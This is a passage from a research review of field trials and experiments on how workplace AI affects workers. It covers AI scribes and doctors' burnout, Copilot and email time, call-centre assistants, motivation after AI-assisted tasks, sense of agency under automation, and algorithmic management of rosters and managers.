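| Task load (0–400) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion (0–4) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

The 9.5% saving with Nabla is an average over all visits, including the majority in which doctors didn't use it. If the whole saving came from visits in which they did use it, note time in those visits fell by about a third.

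DAX saved no detectable time, but its users' scores improved at least as much as Nabla users' scores. The improvements were 6% to 10% of the length of each scale. Two of the six intervals for these scores just include zero, and Lukac and colleagues say that larger trials need to confirm the improvements.

### Why strain might fall when time doesn't

An AI scribe could make writing notes less tiring without making it quicker. A doctor who writes her own notes has to type while the patient talks or remember the details until later. In Olson and colleagues' study, clinicians rated the effort of writing notes at 7.1 out of 10 before using a scribe and 4.5 after a month with one. Their rating of their ability to give patients undivided attention rose from 6.5 to 8.6. Time spent on notes after hours fell by a smaller proportion, from about five hours a week to about four.

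Doctors can also feel pressure from unfinished notes during the day. Mass General Brigham's *Ambient Documentation Technologies Reduce Physician Burnout and Restore ‘Joy’ in Medicine* mentions evidence that anticipating this work contributes to burnout. An AI draft may relieve that pressure even if editing it takes as long as writing a note from scratch.

The relief doctors get from AI scribes may come mainly from handing over documentation, in which case human scribes should help too. Olson and colleagues cite a small study of 37 primary care doctors in which remote human scribes were associated with 85% lower odds of burnout, although the study ran into the pandemic, when burnout was changing for other reasons. Human scribes may also save more time than AI scribes. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a programme at two emergency departments that cut documentation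 time by 36%.

Expectations are another possible explanation. The UCLA doctors necessarily knew whether they had a scribe when they filled in the questionnaires. Those with the new tool may have felt hopeful, and those without it may have felt let down. Optimism could have affected all the wellbeing scores, but it can't have directly affected the time spent on notes, which was measured by computer logs.

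### Less exhaustion but little more fulfilment

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, by Afshar and Baumann, describes a second trial, run by the University of Wisconsin, with 48 doctors and 18 physician assistants or nurse practitioners. All 66 eventually got a scribe called Abridge, but they were randomly assigned to start in one of three waves, six weeks apart. Those still waiting served as the comparison group for those who had started. According to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025), the trial used this design because it wasn't practical to give everyone the tool at once.

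Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that after 24 weeks, on a five-point scale, exhaustion and disengagement from other people fell by 0.44 points, while professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points. Judging by the spread of the practitioners' initial scores, these effects are about 0.6 and 0.2 standard deviations.

The gain in fulfilment was not statistically significant, although its 95% interval (0.004 to 0.28) excludes zero, because the researchers used a 2.5% threshold instead of the usual 5% to account for the trial's two main outcomes. The trial was also too small to detect an effect of 0.2 reliably, so the scribe may have made work slightly more fulfilling.

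The job demands-resources model predicts roughly this pattern, because a scribe removes a demand but adds few resources. The pattern is also some evidence that the practitioners were not just being positive about a new tool, since general enthusiasm should have raised fulfilment about as much as it lowered exhaustion. But they may have expected relief from exhaustion in particular, because that is what scribes are meant to provide.

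The benefit showed no sign of changing during the trial, though it might have if novelty explained it. The trial lasted only a few months, so it doesn't show whether the benefit would last over a medical career.

Unlike the DAX users in Los Angeles, the Wisconsin practitioners saved time, about 22 minutes a day on notes. They may have saved more because they used the scribe more, for a median of 71% of their notes. Their work outside working hours fell by an estimated half an hour a day, but when the researchers left out the most extreme 3% of daily readings, the reduction shrank to 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant.

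Afshar and Baumann's team also interviewed ten of the practitioners. Seven were very positive about the software, and three had mixed but improving views. Nearly all said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if they lost it.

### Answering for the draft

With an AI scribe, doctors also have to check the draft, and its quality depends partly on things they don't control. The UCLA doctors reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". While the Wisconsin team was preparing its trial, a change to a note template cut the accuracy of diagnosis codes from 79% to 35%. Accuracy recovered after the team redesigned the template and trained users.

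Afshar and Baumann add that the supplier can update the software without notice, so a scribe may not work the same way in week 15 as in week 2. Doctors are then responsible for the output of software whose changes they can't predict. In response, Wisconsin monitored the tool centrally, tracking how practitioners used it and investigating sudden changes. Doctors elsewhere may have to notice such changes themselves as they review each note.

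### What a control group adds

The best-known figure on AI scribes comes from a study by Olson and colleagues, which had no control group and included 263 clinicians in six American health systems in 2024. Among the 186 clinicians in the burnout analysis, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with Abridge.

Burnout can fall over a month for reasons unrelated to software. Clinicians may volunteer when they feel overwhelmed, and people who sign up at a low point tend to feel somewhat better a month later with or without the software. A quieter season could also reduce burnout. A control group would have helped account for these changes.

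The survey may also have encouraged favourable answers. It wasn't anonymous, the supplier sent it out at five of the six health systems, and the follow-up questions began with the words "With Abridge". Of the 451 people who took part, 40% did not complete both surveys, and those who disliked the tool may have been most likely to drop out. Some of the study's authors worked for Abridge, although the two who analysed the data received no payment from the company.

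The average change was also smaller than a fall of 13 percentage points suggests. Clinicians counted as burnt out if they chose the third of five answers, "I am beginning to burn out", or a more severe one, so moving down one answer could take someone out of the group. Average burnout fell by 0.47 points on a ten-point scale, or about 0.23 standard deviations. This is smaller than the effect on exhaustion in the Wisconsin trial, so the lack of a control group did not necessarily exaggerate the benefit. However, the two studies used different questions, and the Wisconsin clinicians had the tool for longer.

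A simple before-and-after comparison of the Wisconsin data can mislead. The share of practitioners with high fulfilment rose from 25.8% at the start to 41.5% at the end, but the 0.14-point gain that the trial attributes to the scribe would normally lift only about 6% of practitioners over the threshold for high fulfilment. The rest of the rise could reflect a change over time unrelated to the scribe, or chance, since it amounts to about six people.

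Results from other uncontrolled studies conflict. At Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, burnout was 21.2 percentage points lower after 84 days, but only 22% of the 873 users answered that survey. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found no significant change in burnout at a single medical group. Most clinicians there said they saved hours each week, but computer logs showed that the heaviest users saved 13.6 minutes a day, or just over an hour a week. This gap is a reason to be careful with surveys in which workers estimate their own time savings, such as the Korean one.

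*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 meta-analysis, includes 13 studies of scribes and estimates the range of effects to expect in a new clinic. For burnout, that range includes no effect. A third randomised trial, mentioned in *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, compared two scribes and found less burnout and less time spent on notes. Scribes therefore probably reduce exhaustion on average, but an individual clinic may see no reduction.

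### Less email, the same meetings

The largest office trial tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, a generative AI tool inside Microsoft's email, meeting and document programs. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports on a six-month study of 7,137 employees at 66 large firms. Half of the employees, chosen at random, received a licence. Microsoft ran the trial and employed most of the researchers, but the data came from automatic records of how employees used the programs, not from their opinions.

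Employees with a licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, out of almost 12. Many of them rarely used the tool, so the researchers also estimated the effect on regular users, who used it in at least half the weeks. Having a licence raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points, and dividing 1.3 by 0.36 gives a saving of 3.6 hours a week per regular user. This estimate is too high if occasional users also saved time, because the method assumes they saved none.

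Regular users answered about as many email conversations as before, so they did the same work faster. They also spent about 50 minutes less each week on email outside working hours, a fall of more than a third. This could make it easier to stop thinking about work, but the trial didn't include questions about how they felt.

Employees who had the AI tool spent as long in meetings as before and were the main author of about as many documents, so Dillon and colleagues concluded that they had not taken on new responsibilities. An employee can change how she handles her inbox on her own, but shortening a meeting or reassigning a report requires agreement from colleagues, and few of them had the tool. At the technology company that Ye and Ranganathan studied, where everyone had access to AI, employees did take on work that others used to do.

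An average of zero can also hide differences between firms. In a companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) found that meeting time fell significantly in as many firms as it rose. Copilot use also varied widely, from 6% of weeks in one firm to 75% in another. People's employer predicted their use much better than their earlier work habits did. Training and management may explain this, but the trial had no data on either.

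### A day of product development

*The Cybernetic Teammate* describes an experiment that came closer to changing what people do. At the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, 791 research and commercial staff spent a day in 2024 developing product ideas for their own business units. They were randomly assigned to work alone or in a pair with someone from the other department, and to work with or without a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4.

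Without AI, researchers working alone tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff market-oriented ones, but this difference largely disappeared when they used AI. Individuals with AI also produced solutions about as good as those of pairs without it. People with AI could therefore cover more of a colleague's specialism, which adds variety to a job. But a manager could respond to this result by replacing pairs with individuals, and employees would then lose contact with colleagues, as the waiting staff in the Swedish restaurants did when robots took over trips to the kitchen.

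People who worked alone with AI reported a larger rise in enthusiasm, energy and excitement than people who worked alone without it, by 0.46 standard deviations. Their anxiety, frustration and distress also changed more favourably, by 0.23 standard deviations. Participants had signed up to learn about generative AI, so those who got none may have been disappointed. The researchers reduced this risk by not telling participants that conditions differed. The workshop ended before anyone had to return to ordinary work without AI, so it could not test for the boredom that online experiments have looked for at that stage.

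Participants with AI produced better solutions on average, but were 9 percentage points less likely to expect their solution to rank in the top tenth. Many kept more than three-quarters of the AI's text. Participants with AI picked the best of their five initial ideas about 37% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs without AI. The researchers suggest that people may absorb ideas less deeply when AI helps develop them, which makes the ideas harder to judge. If so, employees could produce better work while feeling less responsible for it, but the experiment did not measure how responsible participants felt.

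### New agents in a call centre

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied an assistant built on GPT-3. An American software company gave the tool to its customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, in late 2020 and early 2021. It read each text chat and suggested replies. Agents could ignore or edit the suggestions and remained responsible for the conversation.

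The company introduced the assistant in stages, mainly because it could train only a few agents at a time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on 5,172 agents to compare those who already had the assistant with those who didn't. Managers chose which agents got it first, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized trial would give.

Agents with the AI assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour, and the least skilled resolved 30% more. Customers became noticeably more polite. They had asked to speak to a manager in about 6% of chats before the assistant was introduced, and this share fell by almost a quarter. Fewer such requests mean that agents face fewer angry conversations and fewer challenges to their competence. The agents' duties stayed the same, but they could handle more of the work themselves.

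Among agents with less than six months' experience, the rate of leaving was also about 10 percentage points lower with the assistant, compared with a usual rate of 25%. This is the least certain of the results, because each agent leaves only once, so the researchers couldn't compare the same agent with and without the assistant. Managers may have given the assistant to people they expected to stay. Better performance may also have saved some new agents from dismissal, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean they liked the job more.

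The study is a rare test of whether AI weakens skills. When technical faults cut off the suggestions, agents who had used the assistant for several months still finished chats faster than before they got it. Agents who had followed the suggestions closely showed a clear improvement, while those who had often ignored them showed none. Bainbridge's concern about loss of skill therefore doesn't seem to apply to these beginners, who were learning from the assistant. It may apply better to the most skilled agents, who followed more of the suggestions over time even though the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

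The gains for agents may not last. Managers told the researchers that companies commonly raise performance targets when too many agents meet them. If an agent's target rose by 15%, they would be under as much pressure with the tool as they were without it.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a more recent field experiment in the customer service department of the Chinese company Alibaba, also found uneven effects. For one fifth of the agents, using AI shortened response times by about 12%. For another fifth, it lengthened them by about 9% and raised the share of customers who made contact again within ten minutes by 3.5 percentage points. Response times don't measure whether the tool annoyed the agents it slowed down, though it may well have.

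### The withdrawn study of scientists

One widely quoted finding should not be counted as evidence. In late 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper claiming that AI had greatly increased discoveries at a materials science laboratory but left 82% of its scientists less satisfied with their work. The drop in satisfaction was plausible because the AI supposedly took over the creative part of the job and left scientists to test its suggestions. Futurism's *More than just embarrassing* notes that *The Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* all covered the paper.

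MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (May 2025) announced that the university had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and had asked for the paper's withdrawal. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent economists thanked in the paper, said that nobody should rely on its findings. The 82% figure still circulates, partly because earlier articles and papers cite it. Dillon and colleagues' paper, dated ten days before MIT's announcement, lists the withdrawn study among the early studies of AI in real workplaces. Neither the figure nor its withdrawal is evidence about whether AI makes scientists unhappy.

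### Faster work in the same jobs

Most of these studies changed how people carried out their tasks, but left their duties much as they were:

| Study | Tool | Length | Effect on duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukac and colleagues | Two scribes, late 2024 | 2 months | Checking replaced some writing |
| Afshar and Baumann | Abridge scribe, under a 2024 contract | 24 weeks | Checking replaced much of the writing |
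| Olson and colleagues | Abridge scribe, 2024 | 30 days | Checking replaced some writing |
| Dillon and colleagues | Microsoft Copilot, 2023–24 | 6 months | None found |
| *The Cybernetic Teammate* | GPT-4, 2024 | 1 day | People worked beyond their specialism |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | GPT-3, 2020–21 | Several months | None, but agents handled more chats |

These trials measure what a tool does inside an existing job, partly because they give the tool to randomly chosen individuals. Managers can hardly redesign a department's jobs around a tool that only some of its staff have. To measure the effect of redesigned jobs, researchers would have to randomly assign whole teams or offices and follow them long enough for managers to change who does what.

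The tools were also less capable than current ones. They drafted text for a person to accept or correct, and none worked through a long task alone, as AI agents now do. A doctor can check a draft for errors against her memory of the conversation she has just had, but someone reviewing several hours of an AI agent's work has much less to compare it with, so the relief that doctors felt may not carry over to that kind of checking.

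Employers may make larger changes once a trial ends. By the time Afshar and Baumann presented their results, 556 practitioners at Wisconsin had the AI scribe, and the number using remote human scribes had fallen from 250 to 35, which saved $4.4 million. The trial measured exhaustion and fulfilment only among practitioners, not among the human scribes whose work the software replaced.

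## Experiments on motivation and felt responsibility

Most people who use AI at work do some tasks with it and others without. The field trials measured how people felt about their work overall, so they could have missed a change in mood when people switch between the two. Online experiments can isolate the effect of switching because the researchers decide what each participant does and in what order.

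### The task after the AI

*Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human’s intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four such experiments with 3,562 participants in total. Each participant did two short professional tasks in a row, such as writing a Facebook post, brainstorming ideas, drafting an email or reviewing a subordinate's performance. Some did both tasks alone, while others used ChatGPT for only the first. *Is your super helpful generative AI partner secretly making your job boring?* (Gülen, 2025) reports that the last experiment added a group that worked alone and then with AI, and another that used AI both times. After each task, participants rated their sense of control, intrinsic motivation and boredom. Independent judges scored the work.

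AI improved the work people did with it. Performance reviews were longer, more analytical and more helpful in tone, and emails were warmer. But people who had used AI did no better on the next task than people who had not, and Gülen reports that they sometimes did slightly worse. The call-centre agents who kept some of their gains during software faults had used their assistant for months, whereas these participants had only one task to learn from.

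In an article for managers, reprinted as the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*, the researchers report that when AI users moved to the unaided task, their intrinsic motivation fell by 11% on average and their boredom rose by 20%. Both measures stayed about the same for people who worked without AI throughout. The AI users also felt more in control once they stopped using AI.

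These figures describe a change between two tasks, so they show little about how motivated people were while using AI. Suppose people who work alone rate their motivation at 5.0 out of 7 for both tasks. If AI users go from 5.6 to 5.0, their motivation falls by 11%, but they end up as motivated as people who work alone and enjoyed the first task more. If they go from 5.0 to 4.45, the fall is also 11%, but they end up less motivated than people who work alone, and only this case should worry an employer much.

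In the last experiment, Gülen reports that people who went from working alone to working with AI also became less motivated and felt less in control. This is some evidence against the first case, because their motivation should have risen if AI simply made tasks more enjoyable. People may find it off-putting to change how they work, whether they start or stop using AI.

Participants rated one short task. Braun's *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (*Fortune*, 2025) goes well beyond this evidence with its headline claim that AI "makes employees bored with their jobs".

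Wu and colleagues suggest that AI takes over the most demanding part of a task and leaves people feeling less in charge and less absorbed. That could explain low motivation during the AI task, but not why motivation fell further afterwards, when people had the demanding part back and felt more in control. According to self-determination theory, feeling more in control should increase motivation. One possible explanation comes from *Perceptions of Control Influence Feelings of Boredom*, which found more boredom at both low and high levels of perceived control. The paper's explanation for boredom at high levels is that people have nothing left to learn from a task they have mastered, which may well be true of a routine email.

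### Boredom by contrast

A task can also seem dull because the one before it was interesting. Shin and Grant (2019), in *Bored by Interest*, tested this without any AI. They had 255 American students spend ten minutes finding YouTube videos and five minutes watching one. The students then either copied names and numbers from a phone book or played an online puzzle game. These are the average results for those who got the phone book:

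| Videos in the first task | Entries copied correctly | Boredom while copying (1–7) | Motivation for copying (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths tutorials | 24 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Tips for everyday life | 37 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| Whatever they found most interesting | 26 | 5.0 | 2.3 |

Students who had looked for the most interesting videos were about 0.6 standard deviations more bored by the phone book than those who had looked for tips, and they copied fewer entries correctly. The first task did not detectably affect performance in the puzzle game, so contrast seems to do harm only when the next task is dull.

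Contrast could therefore explain the boredom that Wu's participants reported, but motivation for the phone book task did not differ between the groups. That motivation was already near the bottom of the scale, though, and motivation for an email task has more room to fall. Students with the interesting topic could watch any video they had found, while the researchers assigned the others a maths tutorial, so some of the boredom may have come from losing that freedom.

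In the same paper, a survey of 105 salespeople at a Seoul department store found a similar pattern. Salespeople whose favourite task was moderately motivating got the highest supervisor ratings on their less interesting tasks. Ratings were lower when the favourite task was only slightly motivating or highly motivating. But salespeople may also put more effort into one task because they are bad at the others.

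### Copying, collaborating and confirming

Contrast can explain the drop after AI use only if people enjoyed the task more with AI. Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes a 2026 experiment in which Elena Hayoung Lee, Yidan Yin and colleagues measured enjoyment. About 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management did two writing tasks like those in their own jobs. For the first task, each person either wrote unaided, developed their own ideas with AI, or copied and pasted the AI's output. Everyone did the second task unaided, and the session took 20 to 30 minutes.

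People who copied enjoyed the first task more than people who wrote unaided and were more satisfied with the result, by up to 29%. But they felt nearly 20% less ownership of the work, found it almost 10% less meaningful and were almost 10% less confident that they could do it without AI. After the second task, they were 21% less satisfied with the result than a control group that had written unaided both times, so the shortfall was not just a drop from their own earlier high.

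The swing in satisfaction looks like a contrast effect. The loss of confidence and meaning lasted through the second task and probably has another cause. Yin suggests that people who watch AI do their task well start to feel that nobody needs them. Those who developed their own ideas with AI showed little of this, and their satisfaction fell less afterwards. An employer who asks only whether staff enjoy using AI could therefore unintentionally encourage them to copy its output.

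Copying was less popular in a longer and more creative task. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) had 285 students write a 1,000-word story alone on one day and another with ChatGPT on the next. The researchers randomly assigned each student to only approve or reject what ChatGPT wrote, to supply the idea and outline and let it do the drafting, or to work with it throughout.

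The students who only approved or rejected text were the least satisfied on the second day and expressed less pride in their stories. Their rating of how flexible the process was fell from 5.1 to 4.3 out of 7. However, the groups' changes in satisfaction between the two days did not differ significantly, so the effect may be small.

People may be happy to let AI write a routine work email but not a story they want to call their own. The students also had up to 105 minutes, and those who only approved text were told not to add ideas, a stricter rule than most offices would impose. In both experiments, people felt less ownership or pride when the AI supplied all the ideas.

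AI can also change how much effort is worth making. *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, by Chen, Gong and colleagues, found in an experiment with professional illustrators that AI made quality improve faster at first but sharply reduced how much further effort added. An illustrator might then stop early because more work would improve the result only slightly, and an observer could mistake this for boredom.

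### Pressing the button

Felt responsibility depends partly on the more basic feeling that one's own action caused the outcome, which psychologists call the sense of agency. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) measured this sense in 13 people who supervised a simulated aircraft and steered it away from other traffic.

The software always detected the other aircraft. At the lowest level of automation, the participant chose a new heading, entered it and pressed a button to carry it out. At the second level, the software chose the heading. At the third, it also entered the heading, so the participant only had to press the button. At the highest level, the participant just watched.

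Participants rated how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre. They also estimated the time between pressing the button and seeing the result, because people tend to perceive this gap as shorter when they act voluntarily. Both measures indicated a weaker sense of control with each step up in automation.

At the first three levels, participants had to press the same button before the aircraft would turn, but they felt less like the cause when the software had made the choice. A caseworker who clicks to approve a proposed decision is in a similar position, although she may know more about the case than these participants knew about aircraft, since they had no particular flying expertise.

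Automation can sometimes strengthen people's feeling of control. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) describes an experiment in which a computer ignored people's wrong commands in a pointing task. The participants had less control than before but felt they had more. Other researchers found that assistance strengthened the feeling until automation passed about 90%, when people could no longer credit themselves with the good performance. The results may differ because the computer in the pointing task corrected what people were already doing, whereas the aircraft software took whole steps away from them.

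In their own experiment, Vantrepotte and colleagues analysed data from 34 people who judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. On some trials, the software made the choice. Participants seemed to feel more control when the software displayed its confidence in each answer. But the experiment measured this feeling only through time estimates, and *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* concludes that these mainly reflect how predictable a result is. This is less of a problem for the aircraft study, where participants' direct ratings agreed with their time estimates.

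People who give instructions may feel less responsible too. The review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which people felt less agency when they followed orders than when they chose freely. Those who gave the orders also felt less agency than when they acted themselves. If the same is true of instructions to software, an employee who delegates a report to an AI agent may feel less responsible for errors in it than if she had written it herself.

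Adjustable automation, which lets users decide how much the software does, might protect their sense of control. The aircraft experiment could not test this because the researchers set the level of automation. A user who chose a high level might feel responsible for that choice but still feel little control over individual manoeuvres.

### Blame for following or overruling a machine

People may blame an employee for an outcome the employee felt little control over. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice before a patient came to harm. When the AI recommended standard care, participants held the doctor less liable for following the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not protect the doctor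 in the same way. A doctor who fears being sued therefore has a reason to follow advice to give standard care, even if she thinks the patient is an exception.

Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about fatal crashes in which a human and a machine shared control. When only one made an error, participants mostly blamed the one that erred. When both did, participants blamed the machine less than the human. An employee who approves a faulty recommendation could likewise take most of the blame for an error that began in the software. However, the participants were strangers judging invented crashes, and a manager who knows how little time staff have to check each recommendation might judge the employee more kindly.

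### An AI that speaks up in meetings

The AI in most of these experiments waited for instructions. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *The New Social Image*, asked how people would feel about one that did not. They showed 50 people four videos of a team meeting with a talking AI, a loudspeaker in a decorated pot. The AI gave either good or poor suggestions, and it either waited for the team leader to ask or kept volunteering them. Half the participants, who were supervisors themselves, answered as the team leader. The other half answered as team members and rated the leader's job. The table averages the two groups:

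| The AI in the meeting | Leader's accountability (1–7) | Leader's confidence in own ability (1–7) | Leader's autonomy (1–5) | Motivating potential (1–125) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor suggestions, when asked | 5.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 47 |
| Poor suggestions, unasked | 5.7 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 42 |
| Good suggestions, when asked | 5.5 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 45 |
| Good suggestions, unasked | 4.3 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 20 |

The leader's accountability, meaning their sense of duty and responsibility, fell when the AI gave good suggestions without being asked, but not when its unrequested suggestions were poor. Expected job satisfaction followed the same pattern. A leader who corrects a bad suggestion shows skill in front of the team, but when the AI kept offering good ideas over the loudspeaker, participants described the leader as "TAI's assistant", after the AI's name. The leader's confidence was highest when the AI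 gave good suggestions only on request, although accountability and autonomy were slightly higher when the requested suggestions were poor.

Hackman and Oldham's motivating potential score exaggerates the damage. It falls by 56% between the two versions with good suggestions, but a simple sum of the same five job features, which predicts outcomes better, falls by 26%. That is still a large drop for one change in how the AI interacts with people.

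Some of this effect probably comes from the AI talking over people in front of their staff, which proactive software doesn't have to do. It could prepare an agenda overnight, for example. Participants also found it harder to imagine themselves in the scene where the competent AI interrupted (4.0 out of 7) than in the one where it waited (5.4), so they gave the lowest ratings to the job they could picture less well.

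### From half an hour to a career

Short experiments can show which part of a task matters, because researchers can change that part and leave the rest alone, but they are a poor guide to how large an effect will be after a year. Lee's participants switched from AI to unaided work once, while an office worker may do so many times a day. The drop could fade as people get used to switching, or grow into a lasting dislike of unaided work.

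The kind of task that people return to may matter more than the number of switches. Doctors who use an AI scribe to write their notes, which many find a chore, go back to seeing patients. If contrast causes the boredom, they should be less bored than a copywriter who has the AI write her slogans and still does the invoices herself. This may partly explain why the scribe trials found less exhaustion while the online experiments found more boredom, although the two sets of studies also measured different things over very different periods.

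The experiments also remove most of what makes people feel responsible at work. A performance review written for an online study doesn't affect anyone's pay, and the participant who writes it won't have to face the subordinate afterwards. Without these consequences, participants' motivation could be unusually fragile. The experiments could also miss strain that workers would feel, because participants have nothing to fear if they approve a bad AI draft.

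Imagined jobs are even less like real ones. Responses to the meeting videos show what people expect to dislike, and those expectations could influence whether they accept a new system or apply for a job that uses one. But people may misjudge how they would feel after months of working with the AI. By then, the leader might have learned to switch it off or take credit for its ideas.

Nearly all the evidence on motivation consists of ratings, and people can rate a task as interesting without wanting to do it again. *Human-AI interaction in the workplace* (Corgnet, Fumagalli and Rezaei, 2025), a registered trial, instead measures motivation by what people choose to do. Participants design a book cover with either a person or ChatGPT, then choose between a similar task and a repetitive one. The researchers vary the length of the repetitive task to estimate how much participants want to continue.

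Based on their results, Wu and colleagues advise managers to alternate AI-assisted and independent tasks, but this would add more of the switches at which motivation fell. They also suggest starting the day with demanding solo work and leaving AI-assisted tasks until later. That avoids most returns to unaided work but still requires a switch from solo work to AI, which also lowered motivation in their last experiment. An employer could test both schedules fairly cheaply by randomly assigning teams to them for a few months and asking workers about their motivation at the end of each day.

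## Automation of management work

Deciding who does which task, and when, has long been a large part of a manager's job. In many workplaces, software now makes some of these decisions, so managers hand over part of their work and employees get instructions or evaluations from a program instead of a person. The same system can improve the manager's job and worsen the employee's.

The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, a policy brief from an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists 15 uses of algorithmic management, from allocating shifts to detecting fatigue. Many of them don't need AI. Typical examples of the main tasks are:

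| Task | Manager | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning | Hands out jobs each morning | Sends each job to the nearest free worker |
| Scheduling | Drafts the roster and arranges swaps | Forecasts demand and fills the shifts |
| Monitoring | Walks around and asks | Records hours, location and speed |
| Evaluating | Holds a yearly review | Ranks staff on a leaderboard |

### How a roster passes to software

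When the manager of a hypothetical care home draws up the roster by hand, she estimates how many carers each shift needs, checks who is available and fills the shifts. If a night is short-staffed, everyone knows whose decision it was, and she can explain it.

The home then buys a scheduling program that estimates staffing needs from residents' records and proposes a roster that fits the budget head office has entered. The manager changes a few shifts and publishes it. She is still responsible for the result, but the program has compared far more possible rosters than she could. Like Bainbridge's operators, she can therefore only judge whether its proposal looks reasonable.

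Later, the home lets the program publish rosters by itself and send them to carers' phones, and the manager deals only with complaints. One night, two carers struggle because a resident has come back from hospital needing much more help and nobody has updated the record. The carers blame the manager, who didn't choose the staffing. She could blame the nurse who should have updated the record, head office for the budget, or the supplier for a program that gave no warning. The employer is still responsible to the residents, but nobody in the home is clearly accountable for that roster.

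The carers have also lost the chance to persuade a person to change their hours. A carer who needed to leave early on Thursdays could once explain why to someone who knew her. Now she can at most enter a preference in the program.

### Use by country

The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. The table shows the share whose firms had tools of each kind. The European figures are averages for France, Germany, Italy and Spain:

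| | Any tool | Instructing | Monitoring | Evaluating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| Four European countries | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

The gap between countries is especially wide for some intrusive tools. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), from the committee that represents trade unions at the OECD, reports that 55% of American firms monitor employees' conversations and messages, compared with 6% in Europe and 8% in Japan. Across all six countries, more firms use software to reward good performance (23%) than to punish poor performance (14%).

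The American figures imply that nearly every firm with any tool has all three kinds, and more than three-quarters of American managers reported at least ten of the 15 uses. Looser regulation could explain such uniform answers, but so could a tendency to say yes to every item on a list.

The OECD's definition is also very broad. It includes collecting data on workers without processing it, so a firm that only records working hours electronically could count. A firm also counts if it uses a tool on only a few employees. The 79% for Europe therefore doesn't mean that software manages four in five European employees.

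### Better decisions and unclear accountability

Among managers who used the tools, 60% said their decisions had improved, which they attributed to more information, faster decision-making and more autonomy. Software that takes over decisions can still give managers more autonomy, because those who can see hours and output on their own screens no longer have to wait for someone else's report.

The survey's full report, *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), adds that managers often thought the tools had improved their own job satisfaction. The job characteristics model would predict this if managers' autonomy and the range of skills they use both increased. Skills did seem to matter more, as the brief reports that 60% of managers saw a greater need for analytical skills, such as interpreting data, and only 3% saw a smaller one. For social skills, such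 as empathy and resolving conflicts, 32% saw a greater need.

These are managers' opinions of their own decisions, so they don't show that rosters or evaluations improved. Managers may also want to justify a system they helped to choose, as dairy farmers may with their robots. American managers commonly believed that the tools reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase in bias.

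Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used the tools had at least one concern about them. The most common was that accountability is unclear when a decision is wrong (28%). Managers also said that they couldn't follow the software's logic (27%) and that the software didn't adequately protect workers' health (27%). The first two concerns are connected, because managers can hardly answer for decisions they can't follow.

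Concerns were most common in the United States, where firms use the most tools, so the concerns don't seem to come mainly from unfamiliarity with the tools. Nearly 90% of managers said their firm had some safeguard, most often written guidelines. But guidelines on using a scheduling program may not cover who is responsible when a night shift is short-staffed.

### Fewer managers, each with more staff

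Automation can also change how many managers a firm needs, even if it automates only the work of the people they supervise. *The Robot Revolution* (Dixon, Hong and Wu, 2021) studies Canadian firms that bought robots. An earlier version of this research for Canada's statistics agency, *The Employment Consequences of Robots* (Dixon, 2020), reports that investment in robots was associated with more employees in total but fewer managers, and that each remaining manager supervised more people. Firms did not seem to buy robots to cut labour costs.

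The Logic's *The myth of the job killing robot* reports a 15% difference in staff between firms with robots and similar firms without them. It also reports that more managers left or were replaced. One explanation, quoted from the statistics agency, is that robots do some tasks more consistently, so firms need fewer managers to check quality.

Suppose a firm has ten managers and 100 other employees. If the number of other employees grows to 115 and one manager leaves, each remaining manager supervises almost 13 people instead of ten. A manager might then spend less time checking quality but have more holidays to approve and more conflicts to settle. Whether she prefers this job will depend partly on which of those tasks she used to enjoy. The Canadian findings don't cover managers' satisfaction, only how many managers there are.

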